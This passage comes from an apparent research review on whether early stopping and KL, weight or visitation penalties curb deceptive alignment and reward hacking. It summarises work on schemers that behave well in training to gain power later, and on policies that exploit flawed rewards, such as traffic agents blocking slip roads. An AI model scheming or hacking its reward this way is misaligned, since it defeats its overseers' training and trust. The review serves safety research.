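Short training also came up in an online discussion of deceptive alignment. Hubinger and colleagues use this term for a learned optimiser that has a different goal from the training objective but behaves as intended during training because it expects to be modified if it misbehaves. They describe an intermediate stage in which the system pursues a mixture of its own goal and the training objective. They expect this stage to be unstable under extensive training because full compliance scores better.

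A reader asked what would happen if training stopped before the system left that stage. The question was based on 2020 research that found that the most efficient use of computing power was to train very large models on a modest amount of data and stop well before convergence, the point at which further training brings almost no improvement. The reply was that training a huge model for a short time relies heavily on inductive biases, the training procedure's tendencies towards some functions over others, to find the simplest model that fits the data. Learned optimisers, especially deceptive ones, are simple and compressed, so on this view short training might favour them.

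The reply assumes that a short run finds the simplest function available. Evan Hubinger (evhub) made a related argument in *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), taking double descent as evidence that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. A commenter, samsamoa, objected that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary, and disappears when engineers use held-out performance to decide when to stop. Networks trained nearly to zero loss provide only weak evidence about networks whose training stopped much earlier.

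There is also some reason to think that the functions inductive biases favour can take a long time to form. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) explains both phenomena by an inductive bias towards patterns that generalise better but are slower to learn. On this account, a short training run ends with the patterns that are quick to learn, which needn't be the ones with the shortest description.

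The reply seems too confident for this reason, but the original suggestion isn't reassuring either. A system that stops halfway between its own goal and the training objective still has the wrong goal, and it may also be worse at acting as intended. Hubinger and colleagues warn that early in training, what a learned optimiser does can differ arbitrarily far from what the training objective rewards, even on the training distribution.

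### Small weights and short programs

The compression argument applies to weight penalties only if small weights correspond to short descriptions. As the effect of rescaling in normalised networks shows, the two can come apart completely. The strongest theoretical case for a connection comes from Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a function is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat considers transformers that apply the same block of weights repeatedly and store each weight with fixed precision, so that no non-zero weight can be smaller than some value δ. For these networks, as K grows, the smallest weights that can compute a function satisfy

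(smallest ‖θ‖²) / δ² ≈ K / log₂ K

The proof turns a network into a program by listing the network's non-zero weights and their positions, and this list is short if there are few of them. It also turns a program into a network by encoding the program in the pattern of zero and non-zero weights in a matrix and adding a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs the program. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size. The match becomes exact only in the limit of very long programs.

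Rescaling can't get around the penalty here, because a weight can't shrink below δ without becoming zero. K doesn't depend on how long a program runs, so a short search procedure counts as simple even if it takes billions of steps. For these networks, the ideal solution under a suitably chosen weight penalty would therefore be almost as short as possible, which is close to what the compression argument requires.

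But Musat proves this only for the best possible weights, and gradient descent may never find them. The theorem also requires a network that can loop. In an ordinary feed-forward network, each weight acts once per pass, so a search with ten rounds needs ten successive copies of the weights that carry out a round. Training has to learn each copy separately, because the gradient adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss. An algorithm that takes a few lines of code can therefore require many weights.

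Transformers only partly avoid this problem. They apply the same weights to every token of the input, but within a layer they do so in parallel, so the result of one round of search can't become the input of the next. Recurrent networks feed their own state back in, so they can reuse one set of weights for any number of rounds. Hubinger and colleagues expected such networks to be more favourable to learned optimisers. A transformer can get a similar loop by writing intermediate text and reading it back before it answers, and Musat cites proofs that this makes transformers capable of any computation. The objection from fixed depth is therefore much stronger for search within a single pass than for search through lengthy reasoning in text.

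*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) compares residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit without loops needs new gates each time a step is repeated, so its size reflects the total computation as well as the length of the instructions. Jacot notes that finding the smallest circuit works less well than finding the shortest program roughly when a task needs far more running time than its description would suggest. Many search problems are like this, so a preference for small circuits would suppress some of the search procedures that a preference for short programs would favour.

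Jacot links circuit size to a sum of the absolute values of the weights, each scaled according to how much that weight can affect the output, rather than to the ordinary L2 penalty. The link is also loose. If the smallest circuit for a task has 1,000 gates, minimising this sum guarantees only a circuit of up to about a million gates. Together with Musat's result, the link still suggests that whether weight penalties favour search depends much on the architecture. They are most likely to favour it in networks that can reuse their weights in a loop.

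*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) makes a broader objection. Engineers normally fix the amount of computation per pass before training begins, and gradient descent does not strongly favour programs with short descriptions. Search uses computation and memory that could otherwise support a better direct policy, so when computation is fixed, a large collection of heuristics may beat a compact search procedure. According to the post, nobody knows what kinds of program gradient descent selects for in realistic environments, and heuristics could still include some optimisation that doesn't resemble explicit search. Even so, this is a serious objection to inferring that training will find search because search is short to describe.

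### Would a penalty on computation help?

If the danger comes from short programs that run for a long time, penalising computation seems the natural remedy. Hubinger and colleagues considered the most extreme form of this penalty. They speculated that a circuit that solves a problem with the fewest possible gates, or with the shortest possible chain of gates from input to output, can't be a learned optimiser. The reasoning is that a circuit that compares several options does work that a smaller circuit could avoid by having the right answer wired in.

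Later that year, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Hubinger considered whether such a penalty could at least rule out deceptive alignment. It might, because a deceptive system has to work out whether it is still in training, and an honest one can skip that step. He argued that the penalty would not rule out deception if two conditions hold. First, there must be a set of tasks for which the smallest circuit learns a policy from the input and then runs it, such as classifying a new image from a set of labelled images supplied with it. Second, the learned policy must be deceptive for at least one of those tasks.

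Hubinger then combines all the tasks into one large task, in which the circuit may face any of them. The smallest circuit for the large task has to handle them all, so it uses the same learning procedure, which produces a deceptive policy on one of the tasks. The penalty makes the outer circuit small but doesn't make it search for small circuits, because the fastest search procedure does not, in general, find the policy that runs fastest.

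Hubinger's argument does not refute the original conjecture that the smallest circuit never performs a search. Its first condition is that the smallest circuit sometimes does, and it shows what could follow for deception in that case. One commenter noted that the proof would work just as well with any other property in place of deception, and that it actually establishes the equivalence of two open problems.

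Another commenter doubted the first condition, arguing that people use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write down a direct solution, which would be faster if they had one. Since the smallest circuit is by definition the best one that exists, the commenter thought it could be a table of answers, or a set of very good heuristics with a switch between tasks. Hubinger replied that a table grows with every task it has to cover, while a learning procedure doesn't. He found it hard to imagine a large table beating gradient descent at a task like finding the minimum of any given convex function. The commenter accepted that a table would lose on an infinite set of problems, but still expected direct heuristics to beat learning.

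Which side is right depends on how varied the tasks are, as in the toy model. The sceptic's position seems more plausible for a modest range of tasks, and Hubinger's seems more plausible for an open-ended range. Hubinger concluded that a time penalty might be part of a solution but couldn't be the whole of one. Developers would also have to add such a penalty deliberately, since weight decay doesn't penalise time. They could do this by, for example, penalising a model for each word of reasoning it writes.

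### The goal of a simple optimiser

A bias towards simplicity may affect which goal a learned optimiser has, as well as whether one forms. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many goals lead to good behaviour in training but only a few of them are intended, so some of the unintended goals are likely to be simpler. For example, "go to red" may be simpler than "go to the door". They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, although humans care directly about food and pain, which they can perceive. To care about genes, early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA, and nothing in their experience would have helped them build it.

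Suppose training makes a goal half as likely for each extra bit in its description. If the intended goal takes 30 bits and a wrong goal that fits all the training data takes 20, the wrong goal is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. If a stronger penalty made a goal a quarter as likely for each extra bit, the ratio would rise to about a million. More varied training data would help only by ruling out the 20-bit goal. Real training may not follow this rule, but the example shows how regularisation could make a mistaken goal more likely if its penalty grew with description length.

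Hubinger and colleagues argue that a time penalty could make learned optimisers rarer while making their goals worse. Working out from first principles what serves a complicated goal takes computation, so a system under time pressure may do better with a fixed set of proxies, as people do when they avoid pain without thinking about their descendants.

Early stopping might also leave a learned optimiser with a worse goal. To pursue the intended goal by way of a proxy, a system has to know how the proxy relates to that goal as well as how its own actions affect the proxy. Gradient descent tends to build parts that are useful on their own before parts that depend on others, so Hubinger and colleagues expect a system to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps acquire the intended goal later. Stopping in between would leave it pursuing the proxy. But a short run also gives a system less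 opportunity to become deceptively aligned, because it would first have to learn what the training objective is and come to expect the threat of modification to end. These informal arguments do not establish which effect would be larger.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue against inferring that training will probably find a wrong goal because there are many of them. Their main target is *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith, who uses "schemer" for a system that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's counting argument is that a schemer can have almost any goal and still earn high reward, whereas other systems need fairly specific goals to do so. He also discusses a version based on simplicity, in which schemers have an advantage because training can give them very simple goals. In a looser version of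 the counting argument, which he admits is not especially principled, he concludes only that the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there are so many ways to produce one.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They cite an experiment by Caballero and colleagues (2022), who trained a network on 992 four-digit addition problems out of 100 million. Almost every function that gives the right answers to those 992 problems gives wrong answers to nearly all the rest, yet the network learned to add. Networks can also represent the functions that generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data, and their weights were usually close to those of networks that generalised well.

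This objection is decisive against treating all functions that fit the data as equally likely, but less effective against an argument that gives more weight to simple functions. In a later discussion of the essay, from 2025 or after, one commenter argued that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. If a function needs only 30 bits of a 100-bit program, the other 70 can take any values, so 2⁷⁰ programs of that length compute it. If another function needs 40 bits, only 2⁶⁰ do. Counting programs therefore favours the simpler function, and is consistent with the fact that networks learn to add.

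This saves the counting argument by making it depend on the simplicity of the competing goals, which is hard to determine. Another participant in the discussion asked what counting contributes once simplicity supplies the weights. Belrose and Pope object that "simplicity" is ambiguous. If it means whatever training tends to find, it can't be used to predict what training will find. They also think the known biases of networks count against scheming, since networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Other readers thought the comparison with overfitting was unfair, because engineers had spent years developing methods to avoid overfitting, and no one yet has similarly reliable methods against scheming.

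The commenter who defended counting accepted that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceptive system must track both the truth and its cover story. That is evidence against scheming wherever training limits computation, though he thought it might be very weak. He also argued that our assumptions about the system's abilities matter. A network that can't plan can't scheme, but if a network understands its situation and plans well, almost any goal is compatible with good behaviour in training, so the training data no longer rule out simple but wrong goals. Early stopping might help by keeping a system below that level of ability, but it would also make the system less useful.

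Belrose and Pope doubt that we could infer much about a system's behaviour from its internal objective in any case. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. This system is an optimiser, yet they expect that more proposals would lead it to exploit errors in the classifier, by choosing a plan in which the staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. They don't expect it to plot against lawyers. A single example can't show that more capable systems would behave the same way. Even so, the patient doesn't get the operation, because the system searches too hard for a low score on an imperfect measure.

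## Stopping rules and penalties when the reward is imperfect

The hospital system fails because it optimises an imperfect measure too hard, and training can fail in the same way when the proxy reward differs from what the designers want. Researchers can study this failure closely in experiments where they choose both the proxy and the true reward, then measure how the true reward changes as training optimises the proxy.

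### Where training turns a corner

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jacek Karwowski and colleagues, explains the Goodhart effect geometrically for agents with a finite number of states and actions. An agent's occupancy measure lists how often it takes each action in each state, with less weight on later visits. This represents the agent's behaviour as a point in a space with one axis for each state-action pair.

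The points that policies can reach form a polytope, a shape such as a polygon or cube. Each corner corresponds to a policy that always takes the same action in a given state. An agent's total reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so a reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. The true reward and the proxy are directions separated by an angle θ. If θ is 0°, they rank all policies the same way, and if it is 90°, moving straight along one makes no progress along the other.

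Suppose training starts inside the polytope and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. It first moves straight along the proxy direction, and the true reward rises too as long as θ is below 90°. When training reaches a face of the polytope, it turns and slides along the face. Let φ be the angle between the new direction and the proxy direction. The proxy now rises at cos φ times its original rate. If the turn is directly away from the true reward, the angle between the movement and the true reward direction is θ + φ, and the true reward starts to fall once this exceeds 90°. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy direction, so the risk that the true reward will fall grows as training continues.

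The condition θ + φ > 90° is the same as cos φ < sin θ, which leads to a stopping rule. Training should stop before the first step for which

(proxy gain) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) ‖M R₁‖

Here R₁ is the proxy reward, and the distance is between the occupancy measures before and after the step. M removes the part of the reward that points out of the space the polytope occupies, since that part adds the same amount to every policy's return. The length ‖M R₁‖ is then the largest possible proxy gain per unit of movement. Designers can use the rule without knowing the true reward, but they need an upper bound on θ. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the gain per unit of movement keeps falling during training, the rule finds the policy on the path whose lowest possible true reward, over all true rewards within the angle θ, is highest.

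For example, suppose that four steps of equal length raise the proxy by 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 of the maximum. If θ is at most 30°, the threshold is 0.5 and the rule allows three steps. If θ may be as large as 50°, the threshold is about 0.77 and the rule allows only two. The table gives the worst-case true gain from each step, also as a fraction of the maximum.

| Step | Proxy gain | Worst true gain, θ = 30° | Worst true gain, θ = 50° |
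|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.12 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.11 | −0.44 |

The rule can also stop too soon. With θ at 50°, the third step could lower the true reward by 0.23, but if the true reward lay on the other side of the proxy, the same step would raise it by almost 1.0. The rule stops before that step because it is based on the worst case.

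Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids, random networks of up to 512 states and branching trees. They drew pairs of rewards at random and mixed them in different proportions to get proxies at a range of angles. Across 30,400 data points, 19.3 per cent of experiments had a Goodhart drop, in which the true reward rose and then fell. No drop occurred when they applied the rule, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It tended to lose less when θ was small.

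In these tests the experimenters had chosen both rewards, so they could calculate the angle between them. Designers who don't know the true reward have to estimate the angle, and an estimate that is too low can remove the protection. Suppose the designers in the example assume 30° when the angle is really 50° and every turn is away from the true reward. The rule then allows the third step, and the total true gain falls from 0.70 to 0.47. After the fourth step it would be 0.03. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that with a wrong bound, the result may be as bad as with no rule.

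They suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expensive expert judgements of the true reward. But if the experts judge only ordinary behaviour, they may miss errors in states that only a heavily optimised agent reaches. The rule also requires an estimate of the occupancy measure, which takes a lot of computation and is noisy for large systems. Nobody has shown that the rule works for a language model.

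The same geometry gives a penalty that training can subtract from the proxy reward. It applies to the component of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the proxy direction and is proportional to tan θ, so it grows without limit as θ approaches 90°. Maximising the penalised objective finds the policy with the best worst case in the whole polytope, whereas early stopping can only select a policy on the training path. Both methods require the same bound on θ.

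### Over-optimising a reward model

The best-known measurements of the Goodhart effect in language models come from Gao and colleagues in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then optimised language models against the proxies.

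The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They found that two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

In these formulas, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting level at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula based on results for at most 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

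Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the language model could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More comparison data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Increasing the language model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The formula again described the results well, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score, so training without an explicit reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation.

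Collecting fresh judgements during training reduces over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should raise the final gold score by β d log k. Each extra round adds less, with the second adding 0.69 β d and the fourth 0.29 β d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated such rounds and found that over-optimisation decreased from one round to the next, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

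### A KL penalty compared with stopping early

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. They found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and that the penalty just made the score level off earlier, an effect they called "akin to early stopping". At any distance, the runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurable improvement in gold score, so the proxy was a more misleading measure of quality.

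They warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far the model moves from its own recent versions even without a KL penalty. This limit seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

In one simple case the match between the two methods is exact. Imagine a model with a separate probability for each answer. At each step, training multiplies every probability by exp(a r), where r is the proxy reward of the answer and a is the step size, and rescales them so that they add up to one. After t steps, the probability of an answer y is

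π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(a t r(y))

The policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty of strength β is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y) / β)

The penalty and early stopping give identical results when β = 1/(a t), which resembles Bishop's result that training for longer acts like weakening an L2 penalty. Suppose the model begins by giving a dull answer 90 per cent of the time, a good one 9 per cent and a misleading one 1 per cent. Their proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, and their true rewards are 0, 2 and −1. When 1/β is 0, 1, 2 and 3, the average true reward is 0.17, 0.64, 0.59 and −0.07 respectively, while the average proxy reward rises from 0.21 to 2.67. Either setting β = 1 or stopping at t = 1/a gives the true reward of 0.64.

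A real language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so changing one answer's probability changes others too, and the match may not hold. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. (Reward hacking means earning a high proxy reward by exploiting its errors.) Placing a ceiling on the reward had a similar effect. The stronger penalty helped, but stopping the run with the weaker penalty sooner might have helped just as much.

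*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) directly compares early stopping with a penalty. The researchers trained Llama2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, against an ordinary reward model and used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop. According to GPT-4's judgements on two sets of instructions, this worked better than adding a KL penalty. They attribute the difference to the penalty limiting how much the model can learn. But the detector also supplied information that a fixed penalty doesn't use, so the comparison doesn't establish that stopping is better in itself.

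Another experiment suggests that over-optimisation depends on more than how far a model moves from its starting point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that with a KL penalty of any strength, the gold reward rose consistently only while the model stayed close to its starting point. Penalising answers unlike those the reward model had learned from avoided over-optimisation at greater distances. A model can therefore move a long way safely if it stays where the reward model is accurate, but even a short move can lead to over-optimisation if it takes the model outside that region.

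*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program or another model checks the answers. A KL penalty limits how much the model changes, but not in which direction. If a checker accepts both a correct answer and a faulty one, they get the same reward, and therefore the same exponential factor in the formula for the best penalised policy. A model that began by giving the correct answer three times as often as the faulty one will still do so, however strong the penalty is.

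Preserving that ratio helps only if training would otherwise make it worse. In one setting tested in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made faulty but accepted answers rarer than the starting model's ratio implied. Raising β to 0.3 undid this improvement and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. In other settings, faulty answers completely replaced correct ones, and accuracy fell from 0.926 to zero. A penalty that preserved the original ratio would presumably have helped there, but developers would have to know in advance which case they were in.

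### Better signals for stopping and better penalties

Since distance is an imperfect guide, a stopping rule based on quality might work better. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a patience rule that uses an outside evaluation score instead of held-out loss. It ends a run after a set number of consecutive drops in the score and keeps the best checkpoint. On a workload in which 80 per cent of jobs used reinforcement learning from human feedback, it caught 99 per cent of the runs with reward hacking and wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of the others. Stopping every run at the same fraction of its length wrongly ended 65 per cent of the runs without reward hacking, while stopping runs when the loss levelled off caught only 38 per cent of those with it.

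These results depend on an evaluation that the model hasn't learned to exploit. The rule still worked with moderate noise added to the scores, but noise is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. If the evaluation shared the proxy's errors, its scores would keep rising as the model got worse, and consecutive drops might never occur.

The stopping rule also has to take effect quickly. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning pushed the proxy reward to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, and by the second epoch the true reward had fallen to zero. Instead of stopping early, the paper restricts updates to a few directions taken from a clean training run. With five such directions, the true reward was still 0.529 after two epochs. With only one, hacking took even longer to appear, but the model had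 less room to learn.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to steer training towards solutions where the reward is reliable. They subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of the reward's gradient, arguing that slight changes to a model that has learned to hack its reward would often reduce that reward sharply. In one experiment, a small model was trained on school mathematics with another language model judging its answers, and the gradient grew just as the small model's true performance collapsed. The penalty prevented this collapse and did better than a KL penalty across their experiments.

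Their theory doesn't rule out a flat region in which the reward is wrong throughout. In the experiments with trusted directions, gradient regularisation delayed hacking only slightly, and the true reward still fell to zero by the second epoch. The two sets of experiments used different tasks and settings, so they don't show that the method fails in general. But developers can't count on gradient regularisation to work in a new setting without testing it there.

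*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) addresses the direction of each update more directly. In its training method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. An error in the reward model does most harm when it puts an answer on the wrong side of the average. The method therefore calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to move each answer across the average, and gives less weight to answers that a small change would move. In summarisation and instruction-following tests with a gold reward model, this method had the highest win rate in most settings.

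A KL penalty was still the most common form of regularisation in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which notes that many alternatives appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. Ackermann and colleagues report that some recent projects with rule-based rewards, including GLM-4.5, have dropped the penalty because it slows training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy without improving the proxy.

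### Large proxy gains from small changes

Even a very strong KL penalty may not limit the damage if the reward's errors can be extremely large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. Whether a small KL divergence keeps the error's effect small depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, this probability falls at least exponentially. In a heavy-tailed distribution it falls more slowly than any exponential, so extreme errors are much more likely.

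Their proof constructs a policy that behaves like the starting model almost all the time but occasionally gives an answer whose error exceeds some large value t. If it does this with probability 10/t, those answers raise the average proxy reward by about 10 or more. The KL cost of the change is roughly

(10/t) × log( (10/t) / P(t) )

where P(t) is the probability that the starting model gives such an answer. The table compares this cost for a heavy tail, with P(t) = 1/t³, and a light one, with P(t) = exp(−t).

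| Error threshold t | Share of extreme answers | KL cost with heavy tail | KL cost with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 nats | 10 nats |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, a policy can achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, by making its extreme answers rarer and more extreme. It gives the same answers as that model the rest of the time, so the average true reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. With the light tail, the KL divergence doesn't fall below about 10 nats, however extreme the answers.

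*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found a related problem without considering KL divergence. If the difference between a measure and the goal follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the options that score highest on the measure. Choosing from these options is then worse than choosing from those that score slightly lower.

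Light-tailed error isn't enough to make optimisation safe, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward can grow without limit as the penalty weakens if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. They also give an example without independence, where the error averages zero at every level of quality but is large for mediocre answers and absent for very good or very bad ones. The highest scores then go mostly to mediocre answers whose errors raise their scores, and as optimisation increases, the average true reward returns to its starting value.

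To find out whether real reward models produce light-tailed or heavy-tailed scores, the researchers tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and a 7-billion-parameter model called Starling. Both models scored 30,000 random strings of text, and Starling also scored 16,000 strings written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

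They also searched for text that Starling would score highly. The best example they found scored about 2.2, compared with an average of about 0.3, but the language model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Writing it one per cent of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They couldn't search all possible text, so more extreme examples may exist. Heavy tails only imply that a bad policy with a low KL divergence exists, and training might not find it.

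If the measurements by Kwa and colleagues are representative, heavy tails don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that experiment were connected to the true reward, and they conclude that the KL penalty can't be the only reason that training with imperfect reward models has worked. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also reports that common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. It had to add heavy tails artificially to test a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which can penalise making rare answers common more heavily than the KL penalty does.

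The heavy-tail problem could become more important if developers use rewards from the outside world. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but it would also remove the agent's incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A checker that awards either zero or one is already capped, though it can still accept faulty answers.

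### Penalising where an agent ends up

The usual KL penalty compares two policies' actions in each state, but over many steps, small changes in action can add up to a large change in outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates this with a simulated system that gives insulin to people with diabetes. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the system learns to give slightly less. Each dose is close to what the original policy would have given, but the patient's glucose level gradually moves far outside the healthy range.

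They propose a penalty on the difference between the policies' occupancy measures, the same frequencies that form the polytope in Karwowski and colleagues' explanation. This penalty increases when glucose changes, because the patient spends time in states that used to be rare. They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence, which grows much faster when rare situations become common. Each visit to a state–action pair that has become 1,000 times as common contributes about 6.9 to the KL divergence and 999 to the χ² divergence.

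Their argument starts from what makes a proxy reasonable in the first place. Designers choose a measure that goes with success in the behaviour they are used to, so Laidlaw and colleagues assume a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a familiar base policy. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of standard deviation. With a correlation of 0.6, a proxy gain of 2 and a χ² divergence of 4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.67. If the same proxy gain came with a divergence of 9, the lower limit would be −0.67, and the policy might be worse than the one it replaced. Like the angle θ, the correlation is something that designers have to estimate, but they can do so from behaviour they already have.

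Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher values are better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
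| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training on the proxy produced a much worse policy than the base policy in every simulation. In the traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded high average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the slip roads so that vehicles already on the motorway could go faster. A KL penalty on actions prevented these failures but gave no real improvement in the pandemic and insulin simulations. Penalties on the states visited did better in all four simulations, but the best one in the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty, achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

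These figures use the best penalty strength for each method. Developers who can't measure the true reward have no sure way to find that strength, though visitation penalties worked over a wider range of strengths. Estimating how often an agent visits each state also requires an additional network, which may introduce errors.

A later test in other grid worlds was less encouraging. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared a safe policy, a hacking policy and one trained on the true reward, and checked for each of ten random seeds whether any strength of visitation penalty would rank the third policy first. With a χ² penalty and one way of choosing actions, a suitable strength existed for every seed in one environment and for none in the other three. With another way of choosing actions, a suitable strength existed for six, four, three and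 none of the ten seeds in the four environments.

Suppose, for example, that the safe policy has a proxy reward of 10, the good one 12 and the hacking one 20, and that their distances from the safe policy are 0, 2 and 5. The good policy beats the safe one only if the penalty per unit of distance is less than 1, and beats the hacking one only if it is more than about 2.7. No penalty satisfies both conditions. A visitation penalty works best when hacking takes the agent much further from familiar behaviour than real improvement does, but even then it can fail if real improvement raises the proxy reward only slightly.

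*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the correlation assumption differently, by training against the worst reward consistent with it. Like the optimal stopping rule, this approach is cautious and depends on an assumption about how wrong the proxy could be.

For a chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt, penalising actions is the same as penalising visits, because the answer is the whole outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues did find that χ² divergence worked better than KL divergence in this case, raising the gold reward from 16.37 to 16.94 rather than 16.81. They expected the choice between actions and visits to matter once developers trained language models to use tools and hold long conversations. Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tail result still applies to a KL penalty on visits, because their argument doesn't depend on whether the divergence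 is measured over actions or states.

### A correct reward and a mistaken goal

All these results concern how an agent behaves when its reward is wrong. None of the experiments examined what objective, if any, the trained network represented internally. A planner and a table of stored moves that behave identically have the same occupancy measure, so a visitation penalty, like a KL penalty, is the same for both.

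A network can also learn the wrong goal from a reward with no errors. In the mazes with red doors, the reward is exactly what the designers want, so the angle between the proxy and the true reward is zero. The threshold in the stopping rule is then also zero, so the rule allows training to continue as long as the reward keeps rising, even if the agent is learning to look for red things.

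## Experiments on small networks: which internal algorithm survives

To find out how limits on training affect a network's internal algorithm, researchers need a network small enough to inspect and a task it can solve in more than one way. Most of these experiments use small transformers and compare in-context learning with in-weights learning. With in-context learning, the network works out the answer from examples in its input, without changing its weights. With in-weights learning, it recalls associations stored in its weights during training. The first is a general procedure and the second is closer to a table of answers, so the comparison resembles the choice between search and stored heuristics.

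### A learning procedure inside a network

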